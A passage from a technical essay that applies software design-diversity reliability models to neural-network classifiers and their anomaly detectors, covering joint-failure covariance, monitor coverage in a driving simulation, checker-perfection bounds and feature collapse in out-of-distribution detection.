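The covariance is positive if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. In the earlier illustration of a network and detector tested on 1,000 inputs, the joint failure rate of 0.16 was the sum of the 0.08 expected if their failures were independent and a covariance of 0.08.

### Two methods with different weaknesses

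Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them come from two different ones, which might use different programming languages or testing methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ(A)] × E[θ(B)] + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

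A covariance can be negative, so two such programs could fail together less often than programs that fail independently. Suppose method A has the difficulties in the example above. Method B also has a difficulty of 0.3 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.01 on the rest, but its hard inputs may differ from A's.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
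|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0091 | 6 times |
| 50% | 0.0049 | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 0.0015 | equal |
| 0% | 0.0007 | 0.45 times |

Even when half of A's hard inputs are easy for B, the programs fail together three times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The covariance is negative only if the two sets of hard inputs overlap less than they would by chance. Joint failures disappear only if, on every input, at least one method has a difficulty of exactly zero.

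Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs because an awkward special case is often awkward in any programming language. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) report in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* that, in Knight and Leveson's data, pairs with one program from each university failed together 30 times as often as independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

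Even parts that measure different things may fail on the same inputs. A reactor might have two shutdown channels, one that reads temperature and one that reads pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, expect failures of even these channels to be positively correlated in general, because some emergencies are harder than others for the designers of both channels to handle correctly. They consider this kind of diversity a good way to pursue reliability, but they don't think it justifies assuming that the channels fail independently.

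Deliberate differences can help without a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller proved that if two programs by method A are as reliable a pair as two programs by method B, then a mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. The proof is short. On every input (θ(A) − θ(B))² is at least zero, so

θ(A) × θ(B) ≤ [θ(A)² + θ(B)²] / 2

Averaged over inputs, the left side is the joint failure rate of the mixed pair, and the right side is the mean of the joint failure rates of the two unmixed pairs. A manager with no reason to prefer either method should therefore use both.

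The theorem can fail if the unmixed pairs are not equally good. For example, a method C that fails with probability 0.3 on every input has zero covariance with A, because its difficulty never varies. But a pair made with A and C has a joint failure rate of 0.039 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0117, which is worse than the 0.0091 of two programs made with A. The theorem also covers only systems that fail when both programs fail. For a two-out-of-three vote, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that a project could apply in practice, and Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make such a system less reliable.

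### Events that affect both programs

All of these formulas for separately developed programs assume that, on any given input, one program's failure is independent of the other's. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, examine what happens when this assumption is false. It is false when something that could have turned out differently affects both programs, such as a correction to the specification or a choice of test cases. It can still hold when the programmers share an education. Programmers who learned from the same textbooks may have the same blind spots, but the model already includes these as inputs of high difficulty.

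Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, worked out the case of test cases. Here is a small example with made-up numbers. Before testing, 30% of programs fail on a certain input. There are two possible test suites, and a project picks one at random. One suite exposes the fault, so the developers fix it. The other misses it. After testing, a program fails on this input with probability 0.15. If each program gets its own randomly picked suite, both fail with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. If both programs go through the same suite, the probability is

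0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045

which is twice as high. A failure of one program now reveals that the project picked the weaker suite, and that the other program went through it too.

The excess of 0.0225 is the variance of this input's difficulty across test suites. It can't be negative when both programs come from the same process. When they come from different processes, Popov and Littlewood get a covariance instead, which in theory can be positive or negative, though they were unsure how realistic a negative one would be. Sharing tests can still make sense despite this result. If good tests are hard to write but easy to run, it may be best to run all of them on both programs. In the example, both programs would then be free of the fault.

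A shared decision can also reduce joint failures. Salako and Strigini suggest that a manager could let each team choose its own algorithm but forbid them to choose the same one. Suppose there are two algorithms, and on some input, programs using one fail with probability 0.3 while programs using the other never fail. If each team picks independently at random, each program fails with probability 0.15, and both fail with probability 0.0225. Under the manager's rule, only one team can use the error-prone algorithm, so the two programs never fail together on this input, and the covariance between their failures is −0.0225.

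Salako and Strigini combine all of this in one formula with three terms:

P(both fail) = E[θ(A)] × E[θ(B)] + Cov(θ(A), θ(B)) + E[C(X)]

C(x) is the covariance that remains at a fixed input x because of shared events. It is +0.0225 for the input in the testing example and −0.0225 for the input in the algorithm example. E[C(X)] is the average of C(x) over inputs.

They also prove when it is better to separate the two developments. Separation means replacing a shared event with two separate ones that have the same probabilities, for example by drawing a test suite for each program instead of one for both. This leaves each program's average reliability unchanged and removes only the covariance due to that event. If the two development processes are identical, separation can never increase the expected rate of joint failures. If they differ, it is guaranteed not to increase that rate when the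 event moves both difficulties in the same direction on every input, as a change of deadline might. If the covariance is negative, it is better to keep the shared event. Cancelling a shared test does not count as separation, since both programs would then keep faults that the test would have found. Because these results are inequalities, they don't show how large the gain would be.

### A network and its detector

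These models describe redundant systems, mostly software, and not neural networks, so applying them to a network and its detector is an inference. The three-term formula still applies because it follows from the law of total covariance, which holds for any two events.

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so repeating it produces a different network each time. Let a(x) be the probability, over repeated training, that the network is wrong on input x. Let s(x) be the probability that the detector is silent on x. Then

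P(wrong and silent) = E[a] × E[s] + Cov(a, s) + E[Cov(wrong, silent | X)]

Cov(a, s) is the covariance of the two difficulties across inputs. It is positive if the inputs that most networks get wrong are also the ones on which most detectors are silent, and it would exist even if the detector shared nothing with the network. "Difficulty" is a loose word for s, since silence is a failure only when the network is wrong. Like φ, the covariance falls when many familiar images that the network gets right are added to the inputs.

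E[Cov(wrong, silent | X)] is the covariance between the network being wrong and the detector being silent at a fixed input, averaged over inputs. Eckhardt and Lee, and Littlewood and Miller, set it to zero because their programs are built separately. A detector fitted to a particular network's activations is not built separately from that network. The same training run determines whether the network gets a new image right, the activations from which the detector learns what is normal, and the activations it reads for the new image.

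Take one overexposed photograph of a white truck, and suppose that 40% of training runs produce a network that gets it wrong and 50% produce a detector that is silent on it. These rates are compatible with very different numbers of joint failures:

| Detector reads | Silent if network is wrong | Silent if network is right | Joint failure rate | Covariance at this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separately trained network | 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
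| The guarded network, whose errors look familiar | 80% | 30% | 0.32 | +0.12 |
| The guarded network, whose errors look strange | 20% | 70% | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The covariance is positive if the truck's features tend to lie among those of aeroplanes in the runs where the network misclassifies it, as in the earlier example. In other runs, the truck's features might be far from those of all training images but still closest to those of trucks, so the network classifies it correctly and the detector raises a false alarm.

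The covariance is negative if the runs that misclassify the image tend to place its features between classes, where the detector flags them as anomalous. When the network classifies the image correctly, the features lie among those of other trucks, and the detector correctly raises no alarm. Reading the guarded network's own activations is an advantage here, because a detector attached to another network could detect that the photograph is difficult in general, but not that this network has misclassified it.

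The models don't settle which case is more common. The guarantee that the extra term is never negative applies to two programs from identical processes, and a network and a detector do different jobs. The software literature doesn't offer a close precedent either. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, extend this kind of modelling to a main program and a checker. They point out that what the checker receives depends on which program it checks, since two programs can give different outputs for the same input. The kind of detector discussed here depends on its network even more, because its standard for what is normal also comes from that network. The closest case in Salako and Strigini is probably one team sending suggestions to the other, and they had no general rule for whether that contact helps.

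Counts from a single network and its detector cannot isolate the covariance at a fixed input. After training, the network is either right or wrong on a given image and the detector is either silent or not, so all the dependence between them appears as one covariance across inputs. To isolate the covariance at a fixed input, one could train several networks in the same way, fit a detector to each, and then swap the detectors so that each is paired with one network but reads the activations of another. Swapping leaves every a(x) and s(x) unchanged on average, so the difference in joint failure rate between the original and swapped pairs would estimate that covariance.

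The swap would not work for images of classes the networks never learned, because the networks misclassify all of them and both covariances are therefore zero.

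## When one part only checks the other

The programs in a voting system all solve the same problem, but a checker only has to accept another part's work or raise an alarm. This can be much easier. For example, a program that computes square roots can be checked by squaring its answer. If it gives 1.5 as the square root of 2, squaring gives 2.25, which exposes the error without the check needing a method for finding roots.

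No reverse calculation of this kind exists for image labels. A detector can't turn the word "cat" back into the original photograph, so it relies on a stand-in, such as how familiar the network's activations are. It also has no answer of its own to compare with the network's. Two voting programs that are both wrong may still give different answers, which reveals the problem, but a detector lets an error through whenever it doesn't flag it.

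Engineers describe how well a checker works by its coverage:

coverage = hazardous failures caught in time / all hazardous failures

In the earlier illustration with 1,000 inputs, the detector flagged 240 of the network's 400 errors. If every error is hazardous and every alarm comes in time, its coverage is 60%, which is one minus the conditional miss rate. In a moving car the timing matters, because an alarm that comes when the car can no longer stop counts as a miss. The rate of uncaught failures is then

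uncaught failures = failure rate × (1 − coverage)

### Self-checks in the interceptor programs

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall, 1990) describes the software experiment that most resembles an activation-reading detector. It reused eight of the 27 student-written interceptor programs to study self-checks, which are pieces of code that test intermediate values while a program runs. A self-check could test, for example, whether a circle that supposedly encloses three points really does. The researchers hired 24 graduate students for a week, three for each program, to work separately. Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone, then read the code and added as many checks to it as they liked, wherever they liked.

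The checks exposed faults that had escaped notice when Knight and Leveson compared 28 programs on a million inputs. Leveson and colleagues attribute this to a self-check's ability to examine the program's internal state, while voting compares final results. That is probably a large advantage in the interceptor task, where a self-check can catch a wrong intermediate result that the OR logic Bishop described would often hide. Voting on internal values would not work, because programs with different designs have different internal values, and forcing them to match would remove the reason for writing several programs.

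However, some students wrote far better checks than others. Some promising checks were in the wrong place and so missed errors, and many checks raised false alarms. Checks based only on the specification were less effective than those checks combined with ones based on the code.

*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (So, Lim and colleagues, 1995) gives counts for four of the eight programs, which had 16 known faults. Voting found 11 faults and the self-check students also found 11, though not all the same ones. These figures overstate the self-checks' performance for two reasons. First, a fault counted as found if any one of the three students assigned to the program found it. Second, the students had spotted seven of their 11 faults while reading the code, which a detector that only runs alongside the program cannot do.

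So and colleagues then had three two-person teams inspect the four programs line by line. Together the teams found 14 faults, although the average team found fewer than half of the known ones. One of the 14 was new. The program calculated the slope of a line from point a to point b, but divided by the horizontal distance from a to a third point, c. It did this only when b and c were so close horizontally that it treated them as equal, so the slope was almost right. One of the 1990 students had missed this mistake when reading the code but had written a check that would have caught it, though no test input ever triggered the check.

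Other evidence also suggests that different methods find different faults. Shimeall's thesis, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, compared voting, run-time checks, testing, code reading and static analysis on a set of independently written versions of a program. According to So and colleagues, voting and testing found the most errors, and each technique tended to find errors that the others missed.

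The 1990 experiment is the strongest precedent for reading a system's internals, but the students knew from the specification and from geometry what an intermediate value ought to be. Nobody has a specification for the 512 features of a white truck. An activation-reading detector instead learns what is normal from the activations that the same network produced for its training images. A student whose only reference was a list of slopes previously computed by the same faulty program would have had little reason to question the next one. The experiment therefore supports reading internals when there is an independent standard to compare them with, but it provides much less evidence about a detector that learns its standard from the system it monitors.

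### A better driver and a less effective monitor

The interceptor programs did not change while the students were checking them, but developers often retrain neural networks. To avoid testing each new network together with its monitor, they could measure the monitor's coverage once and multiply (1 − coverage) by each new network's failure rate, a solution that Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call illusory in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They use a simulated car to show how it can fail.

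A neural network drove the car, and Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It estimated the relative speed of obstacles by tracking them over two successive readings from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that the network did not use. If the car was too close to an obstacle to brake safely, the monitor applied the emergency brakes. Each saved version of the network attempted 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

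To measure coverage, Terrosi and colleagues first let the car drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, a false alarm early in the trip might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard. The limit also meant that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one, so the results are more favourable to it than they would be in real traffic.

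Training made the driver safer between stages C2 and C5, and the monitor less effective:

| Traffic | Driver's crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
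| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With the monitor on, the car crashed more often with C5, the better driver, than with C2 at every level of traffic. The gap was largest with twice the vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor was 0.154 per km for C2 and 0.174 for C5. Combining C5's own crash rate with the monitor's coverage measured on C2 would have given a prediction of 0.107 for C5, which is 39% too low.

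In default traffic, training removed more than half of the driver's crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway but, on balance, none of those it would have missed. C2 would have caused 0.50 crashes per km without the monitor, which prevented 0.38 and missed 0.12. C5 would have caused 0.29, of which the monitor prevented about 0.165 and missed 0.125.

The driver and monitor shared no sensor and no code, and the monitor never changed. Its coverage fell because coverage is an average over the hazards a particular driver creates. Littlewood and colleagues argue more generally that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, since the environment determines how often each input occurs. For a monitor, the driver is part of the environment. If a monitor catches nearly every hazard of one kind and hardly any of another, its coverage depends on the mix, and a driver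 that learns to avoid only the first kind will lower the monitor's coverage.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The results come from one training run of a very poor driver, which at its best crashed about once every three kilometres. Progress was also irregular, with C3 worse than C2. With the monitor on, C5 was much safer than the barely trained C1. Each trip ended at the first crash, so each coverage figure rests on at most 600 crashes and has a standard error of about 0.02. The fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 0.120 to 0.125 crashes per km could easily be. Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers as proof that the effect can occur, and do not claim that it is common.

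That still rules out reusing an old coverage figure without testing. The same caution applies to a network and its detector, because a new version of the network may make fewer errors but a larger share of them on inputs that look familiar. Retraining the network also changes its activations, so a detector that reads them will score the same images differently. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the driver on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage even more. It plausibly could, since the driver would learn to avoid exactly those hazards that the monitor can detect.

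### A checker that might be perfect

A checker that never missed anything would have a coverage of 1 with every driver, and retraining could not lower it. Nobody can be certain that they have built one, but *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that even a fairly high probability that the checker is perfect would be very useful.

The idea grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Two systems there can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults, so assessors required only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably believe its design has no faults.

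Let p(A) be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let p(B) be the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

Suppose that one in 100 simple systems developed in this way has a fault. The other 99 always work, so a pair that includes one of them never fails. For the faulty system, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex one does. The pair then fails as often as the complex system alone, on one demand in 1,000. The probability that the pair fails on a given demand is therefore at most 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000.

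Multiplying two failure rates was a mistake in the earlier cases because both depend on the difficulty of the input. But whether the simple system contains any fault doesn't depend on which input has just occurred, so the covariance between difficulties drops out of the calculation. The worst-case assumption already allows for any dependence between the failures of an imperfect system and its partner.

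Assessors don't know p(A) or p(B) exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the complex system fails in testing, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C for causes common to both:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p(A) × p(B)

With C = 0.00001, p(A) = 0.001 and p(B) = 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002, or two failures in 100,000 demands. Reducing both p(A) and p(B) tenfold would not quite halve the bound, because C would then make up nearly all of it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to the problem of linked doubts in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, for a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect".

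The bound has the same form when a monitor watches a working system. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + f(A) × p(B), where f(A) is the working system's failure rate and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still giving correct commands that never reached the pumps, and the system classified it as healthy. The logic for judging the fuel computers therefore disabled the check on them.

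A monitor can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be wrong. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. The designers of one of its monitors had assumed that such a rate must mean a fault in the data connection, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The readings were correct but the situation was abnormal, as with the brightened photograph of a cat that the network still labels correctly. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong standard for the link between a monitored property and the danger it is meant to indicate. The link holds in some situations and fails in others, so engineers have to measure how reliable it is.

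### Whether a learned detector could qualify

Littlewood and Rushby write that a single failure in testing disproves a claim that the checker is perfect, and that developers must then replace the whole checker. The best of the four scores compared earlier missed 29% of unfamiliar images on average. Once a detector has missed an error, p(B), the probability that it is imperfect, is 1, and the bound equals the network's own failure rate, as if there were no detector.

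Adjusting the detector's threshold doesn't help. A detector that raises an alarm on every input never misses an error, but it is useless. A useful threshold has to let most familiar inputs pass, and in practice some of the network's errors pass with them. The bound therefore doesn't improve when a detector catches most errors but not all.

The nearest-neighbour score is a short calculation, so an engineer could probably prove formally that a program computes the distance correctly and raises an alarm whenever it exceeds the limit. But the proof would not show that every wrong answer produces a large distance. That has to be tested by experiment, and the experiments with unfamiliar images have already shown it to be false.

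Simplicity alone doesn't make a checker perfect either. The LiDAR monitor in the driving experiment had no learned parts and followed a one-sentence rule, but its coverage never exceeded 0.76. A claim of perfection is more believable for a narrower property, such as whether the camera has delivered a new frame in the last tenth of a second. That checker could be close to perfect, but it would catch only failures caused by a frozen camera, not those where the network mislabels a clear, recent image.

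Some learned monitors don't read the network's activations. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one that receives the same inputs as the network it monitors and predicts the safety risk of the network's output. If the risk is high, the system can switch to a fallback. This monitor doesn't depend on the network's features, but a dirty lens would still affect both, so M includes any failures this causes. Because the monitor also learns from examples, there is no more reason to expect perfection from it than from the network.

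For a detector that reads activations, M is much larger. The network's layers supply both the answer and the evidence for checking it, so M must include every error that arises because those layers give an unfamiliar image the features of a familiar one. In the A340, engineers could fix the shared logic by letting the fuel warning through in all cases, but a network and its detector share most of the network.

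## What the network discards, its detector cannot see

A detector that reads activations computes its score from those activations alone. Let A(x) stand for the activations that input x produces at the layers the detector reads, and let g be the function that turns them into a score, so that s(x) = g(A(x)). For any two inputs x and y,

if A(x) = A(y),

then s(x) = g(A(x)) = g(A(y)) = s(y)

The proof assumes nothing about g, so g can be a distance, a formula applied to the logits, or even a second neural network trained to recognize anomalies. If the detector reads several layers, the activations have to match at all of them.

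Two images rarely produce exactly the same 512 numbers, but overlap between the feature distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images also limits a detector. If each distribution is drawn as a curve enclosing an area of 1, and the two curves overlap by an area of 0.6, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any detector that reads these features add up to at least 60%. With 5% false alarms, it must miss at least 55% of the unfamiliar images. If the curves coincide, its AUROC is 0.5.

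Suppose the network has no class for dogs and gives a photograph of a dog the same features as an ordinary cat. Those features cause both the label "cat" and the detector's failure to raise an alarm. When two of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together, fixing either one would have ended the joint failure, but here fixing the detector helps only if the fix changes what the detector reads.

Researchers call this feature collapse, and it is sometimes harmless. If a brightened photograph of a cat gets the same features as the original, the network labels it correctly and the detector is right not to flag it. Engineers want networks to ignore brightness, but a network that ignores a difference between familiar images may also ignore that difference when it would have shown that an image is unfamiliar.

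### Why classifiers discard information

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a loss, usually −log p(c) for the correct class c, averaged over the training images. Features affect this loss only through the class probabilities. If the training images include cats and trucks but no dogs, a feature that separates cats from trucks reduces the loss, but one that separates cats from dogs does not.

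Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, explains this in terms of information. Naming one of k classes takes log₂ k bits, rounded up, which is four bits for ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits (3,072 numbers of eight bits each). Garrepalli therefore expects a classifier to remove information until little more than the class remains. However, the loss doesn't penalize extra detail, and 512 features can hold far more than four bits, so some of the extra information may survive even though nothing in training protects it.

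In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, where a point from outside both clusters landed on top of one of them. The paper is mainly about deep kernel learning, which replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. The loss in that method encourages this collapse, because one of its terms falls as the features of different inputs line up.

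Li and colleagues produced a similar effect with photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they tested it on images of dogs, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats in a two-dimensional plot of the features. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

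The figure of 0.537 does not prove that the first network discarded the difference between cats and dogs. The Mahalanobis score is only one way to read the activations, and it may have missed a difference that was still there. A two-dimensional plot does not prove it either, because it leaves out 510 of the 512 dimensions.

### Lost information and unused information

Researchers can tell these two failures apart by training an oracle, a detector that learns from labelled examples of the same kinds of unfamiliar images it will be tested on. Developers rarely have such examples in advance, but an oracle's success shows how much usable information the features contain.

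Garrepalli trained a ResNet-34 on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The oracle, a set of 1,000 decision trees that vote, then learned to separate those six classes from the other four using only the network's features. For comparison, Garrepalli trained another network on all ten classes and trained an oracle on its features. Garrepalli repeated the procedure on CIFAR-100, with 80 known classes and 20 new ones.

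| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary score (largest logit) | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, features of a network trained on known classes | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, features of a network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain from 0.776 to 0.905 came from information that was in the features but unused by the ordinary score. The gain from 0.905 to 0.987 came from information that the first network had discarded or never extracted. Unused information therefore explains more of the shortfall than lost information does. On CIFAR-100 both gains are smaller, and the oracle reached only 0.809 even when the network had trained on every class, so much of the difficulty there came from something other than the missing classes.

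An oracle's success proves that information is present, but an oracle can also miss information that is there. On CIFAR-100, the first version of the oracle scored 0.789 and a second version, which learned to name individual classes, scored 0.803 on the same features, so the first had evidently missed something.

Garrepalli also trained a network to reconstruct the image from its features while learning to classify. On CIFAR-10 this raised the oracle's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983, so the features now held almost everything needed to recognize the new classes. The best ordinary score rose only from 0.776 to 0.787, because the added information helped little without examples to show which part of it mattered.

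Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with four networks trained on ImageNet-1k and three collections of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (new classes from the same source), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). Their oracle was a linear classifier, which adds up the features with learned weights. They attributed the gap between its AUROC and 1 to indistinguishable features, and called this error irreducible.

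Next they looked for irrelevant features. They found the directions along which the pooled features of familiar and unfamiliar images varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. This improved the score by more than ten points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

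A calculation with invented numbers shows how irrelevant features can hide a clear signal. Suppose that 512 independent features each vary by one standard deviation around their average, and that unfamiliar images differ only in one of them, by three standard deviations. For familiar images, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 512 and typically varies by about 32. The unfamiliar images add 9 to it, which is lost in the variation:

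| Detector reads | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 features | 0.58 |
| 32 features, including the right one | 0.76 |
| Only the right feature | 0.98 |

Developers cannot simply drop the irrelevant features, because a feature's relevance depends on the anomaly. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped the score detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

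Li and colleagues go too far in treating their linear oracle as a limit on every detector that reads features. If clusters of familiar features surround the unfamiliar ones, no linear classifier can separate them, but a detector that measures distance to the nearest cluster might. Some of the error they call irreducible could therefore come from information the oracle doesn't use. A detector must fail with the network when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features, but if it only overlooks a difference between them, a better detector reading the same features could still catch the error.

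### Detecting the absence of familiar features

Detectors that read logits often work fairly well without any examples of anomalies. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that they succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network trained on dogs and trains learns features that respond to fur, muzzles or carriages. A bottle activates fewer of these features, so its largest logit is low and the detector flags it, even without a feature that represents bottles.

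For their first evidence, they trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features each image pushed above a fixed level. The count was about ten for images of those classes and only about six for images of the other four.

Dietterich and Guyer used photographs with outlined objects to check that the missing activity came from the objects and not the background. The network was trained on eight classes, including dogs and trains, and seven others, including cats and cars, were new. They blurred only the object in each photograph of a known class and measured how every feature changed. If blurring reduced a feature's activity, they counted it as a presence feature, meaning one that responds to the object's presence. They then traced the logit of each image from a new class back to the features. For the image the detector rated least familiar, weaker activity in presence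 features that normally support the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally have little activity when the object is present, and count against the class when active, lowered it by another 1.1. All other object-related features together accounted for less than 0.2. Across 857 images of new classes, the supporting presence features caused nearly all the variation in the detector's score.

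This is fairly direct evidence, although the detector itself was weak in this experiment, with an AUROC of 0.67. The hypothesis also made three predictions, which the results bore out with varying force:

- Hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- Training on additional classes should help, because it produces more specific features. Adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes to a network's original ten raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Any theory in which richer features help would predict this as well.
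- The largest logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, because it counts only features relevant to the predicted class. It did, by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10. But in the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, detectors from the Mahalanobis family did best on six of eight networks, so the advantage is not general.

Dietterich and Guyer also cite earlier findings that unfamiliar images produce smaller feature values overall. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) note that other work found the opposite, and they see no consistent pattern across networks and classes. The hypothesis may therefore describe some networks better than others.

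If detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, they should miss any anomaly that contains enough of them. A photograph of a known object beside an unknown one will activate all the features of the known object, so the detector will not flag it. The same applies to a new class that closely resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confuse such classes with familiar ones at high confidence. Dietterich and Guyer expected that attackers could exploit the same weakness by altering an image to raise one logit.

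Their own data contained such misses. The new-class images that the detector scored as most familiar activated the supporting features more strongly than an average image of the predicted class did. The same large logit caused the detector to miss these images and the network to mislabel them.

They suggest locating the objects in a photograph first and scoring each separately. This would help with the photograph of two objects, but not with a single object that resembles a known class. As a more ambitious research direction, they propose training a general detector of interesting image content and raising an alarm when a region has plenty of content but activates few learned features. They did not test this idea. They compare the limitation to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines were virtually blind to lines in the other direction.

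### Larger networks, outliers and generative models

Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based detectors measure whether its label is uncertain. Li and colleagues argue that both are the wrong test for whether the input came from a different source than the training data. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is uncertain about their label even though they are familiar. Logit-based detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident about photographs of striped textures as about familiar images.

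An operator needs to know how often the network and its detector fail together, and the detector's miss rate on unfamiliar data does not measure that. In one test, BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right on 96% of familiar examples. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, logit-based detectors missed at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. But SNLI poses the same kind of question with the same three possible answers, so BART probably answered many of its examples correctly, and a missed alarm on a correct answer is not a joint failure.

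Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies and found that larger networks with broader training do keep more information. At a 5% false-alarm rate, maximum softmax probability missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from across the internet. Even with DINOv2, indistinguishable features lowered AUROC by more than five points, and the best available detector fell well short of the oracle. Some networks improved abruptly after training on ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from that collection, so they were no longer new to those networks.

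Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about the network's own weights. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks towards zero as training data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that used the features of one fixed ResNet-18 and treated only its last layer as uncertain. It got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew. They extend the criticism to ensembles of networks, but this experiment can't support that because every version of the last layer used the same features. Separately trained networks may discard different information. In tests by van Amersfoort and colleagues, an ensemble of five reached an AUROC of 0.967 at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, against 0.932 for a single network.

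Outlier exposure trains the network on a collection of outliers as well, rewarding it for spreading its probability evenly over the classes. The loss becomes

L = (average of −log p(correct class) on familiar images) + α × (average cross-entropy between p and equal probabilities on outliers)

where α sets the weight of the second term. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers they had used. It also lowered the network's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten points. For joint failures that is a poor trade if the altered images are common, since the network makes more errors that the detector then has to catch.

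Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. In one test, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

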